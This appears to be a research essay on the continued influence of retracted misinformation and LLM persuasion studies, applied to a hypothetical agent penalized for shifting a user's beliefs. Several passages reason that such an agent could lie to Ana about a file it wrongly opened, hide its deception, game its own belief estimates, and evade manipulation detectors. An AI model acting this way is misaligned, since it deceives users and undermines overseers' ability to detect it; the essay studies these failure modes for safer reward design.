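Information can keep shaping people's judgements after it is retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. Later in the report, they learn that there was no evidence against the company. They still tend to agree that it dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

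*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* gives several explanations for why people still believe a claim after it is retracted. A retraction that offers no alternative cause leaves the event unexplained, so people fall back on the cause they first heard. They may also remember the claim without the correction, or find the claim more believable because the correction repeated it. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, the claim's lasting influence varies with the credibility of the source, how often people encountered the claim and when the correction came.

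In case A, Ana might accept that finance approved her claim and still put off booking her next trip. If the designer measures only whether she says finance approved it, the penalty returns to zero even though the mistake still affects what she does.

There may be a small sign of this effect when people hear arguments for their theory and then a correction. They ended only 5.8 points below their starting belief in the first study and 3.2 in the second, whereas people who heard only arguments against their theory ended about 12 and 13 points below. The comparison is rough because the model arguing against the theory could use any means to persuade people, while the correcting model only had to rebut false claims.

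In case B, continued influence works against the agent, because what Ana saw on the screen may keep her wary even if she accepts that she was mistaken. This also suggests that the agent would learn to tell her a story about a different document rather than give a flat denial, since the story offers her an explanation for what she saw.

The evidence is less clear for opinions about people. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed results on whether retracted accusations still affect opinions of the accused. One explanation is that the accusations have a lasting effect only when they fit with everything else people know about the accused.

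### Debriefing

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false feedback on how well they had done. Even after the researchers explained that they had fixed the feedback in advance, participants still rated their own ability partly in line with it. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how such impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited, was much better at correcting these ratings.

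The American Psychological Association's ethics code asks researchers who deceive participants to explain the deception as early as is feasible and to let them withdraw their data. It also asks researchers to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did more than explain the deception. They required everyone in the misleading conditions to complete the correction before leaving, and they measured whether it worked.

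Debriefing is the established way to honestly undo a belief that someone has deliberately caused. The participant also learns that the researchers deceived her, which she needs to know to decide whether to withdraw her data or trust the laboratory again. An agent penalized for any difference between her current and earlier beliefs would also be penalized for telling her this, so it would do better to correct the falsehood without admitting the deception.

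### Reinstating a belief that evidence has overturned

Nearly all of these experiments test weakening a false belief, which is a different task from restoring one. To reproduce case B, researchers would have to show people convincing evidence of something and then have a model persuade them to return to their earlier view. None of the trials above did that. In the trials where models successfully argued for false theories, participants were already unsure and had not just seen the theory disproved.

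In the fourth study, people whom a model had talked out of a theory then had a second conversation that corrected any false claims the model had made, and they remained sceptical of the theory. This fits the bound on honest evidence, under which an agent limited to the truth will rarely restore a belief that good evidence has overturned.

Experiments on memory are closer to what Ana went through. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Some then answered misleading questions from a language-model chatbot. They formed about three times as many false memories as people who had no such interview, and the number had not fallen a week later. The chatbot altered details of what witnesses remembered, but the experiment did not test whether it could convince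 anyone that there had been no robbery.

The office agent would also be defending itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that people are harder to persuade when they see a chatbot as politically biased. Ana may similarly discount the agent's story about the screen because she suspects the agent.

Researchers could test case B with little risk. Participants would watch an assistant open a file it didn't need, and a model would then try to restore their earlier belief that the assistant hadn't opened it. The model would be allowed to tell some participants any story, true or false, and to tell others only true statements. Participants would rate the claim immediately and again a week later, and the researchers would then debrief them.

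### Whether the agent can tell

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured how well language models can estimate from a conversation how far someone's belief has moved. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

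The models' predicted changes in belief correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46 and were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Beliefs rose by only 3.3 points on average because rises and falls largely cancelled out, and the standard deviation of the changes was about 22 points. Predicting no change for every participant would have given a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 22 points, compared with 20 for the best model. Giving the models information about people's backgrounds and personalities clearly improved only one model's predictions.

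Shen and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that models systematically underestimate how far people move. GPT-4o predicted an average rise of about 2 points, which is too low, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 5 or 6. DeepSeek-V3.1's prediction was nearly right without the personal information and too low with it.

These errors affect a penalty that the agent computes from its own estimates. Suppose first that the agent registers only 60% of any change, roughly GPT-4o's ratio. When Ana's belief goes from 10% to 90%, the agent registers a rise of 48 points and incurs a penalty of 0.48 per step instead of 0.80. A lie that returns her belief to 10% with 15 steps left then reduces the total penalty by 7.2 instead of 12. The deterrent and the incentive to lie both shrink by 40%, as they would if the designer had made β 40% smaller.

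An agent that overestimates its effect stops too early. Suppose it knows that Ana is at 90% because she told it so, and it counts five points of change for every three that her belief actually moves. Once a message has brought her down to 42%, the agent believes she is back at 10% and stops. In case B, she is still suspicious enough to check the access log. In case A, she still half believes that finance rejected her claim, and the agent has no reason to explain further.

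Random errors don't cancel out either, because the penalty applies to distance in both directions. If the agent's estimates are off by 14 points on average, it still incurs a penalty of about 0.14 per step after Ana has fully returned to her old belief, so it may keep reassuring her when she no longer needs it.

The agent will also favour messages whose effect it overestimates. If the correlation of 0.46 across Shen's participants also holds across different messages to one person, a message whose predicted effect is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a real effect less than half a standard deviation above average. An agent trained on its own estimates could therefore learn to hold conversations that seem to work, whether or not they do.

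A designer can't solve the problem by checking the agent's wording for manipulation. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the same conversations. Only a general persuasiveness score correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.14.

An agent that judged Ana's beliefs by her messages to colleagues could also miss much of how it had changed them. In the fourth study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to a model. Among those the model tried to convince of a theory, the correlation between changes in belief and changes in what they would post was only 0.41. Several models raised private belief by 16 points or more without significantly increasing the share of people willing to post in the theory's favour.
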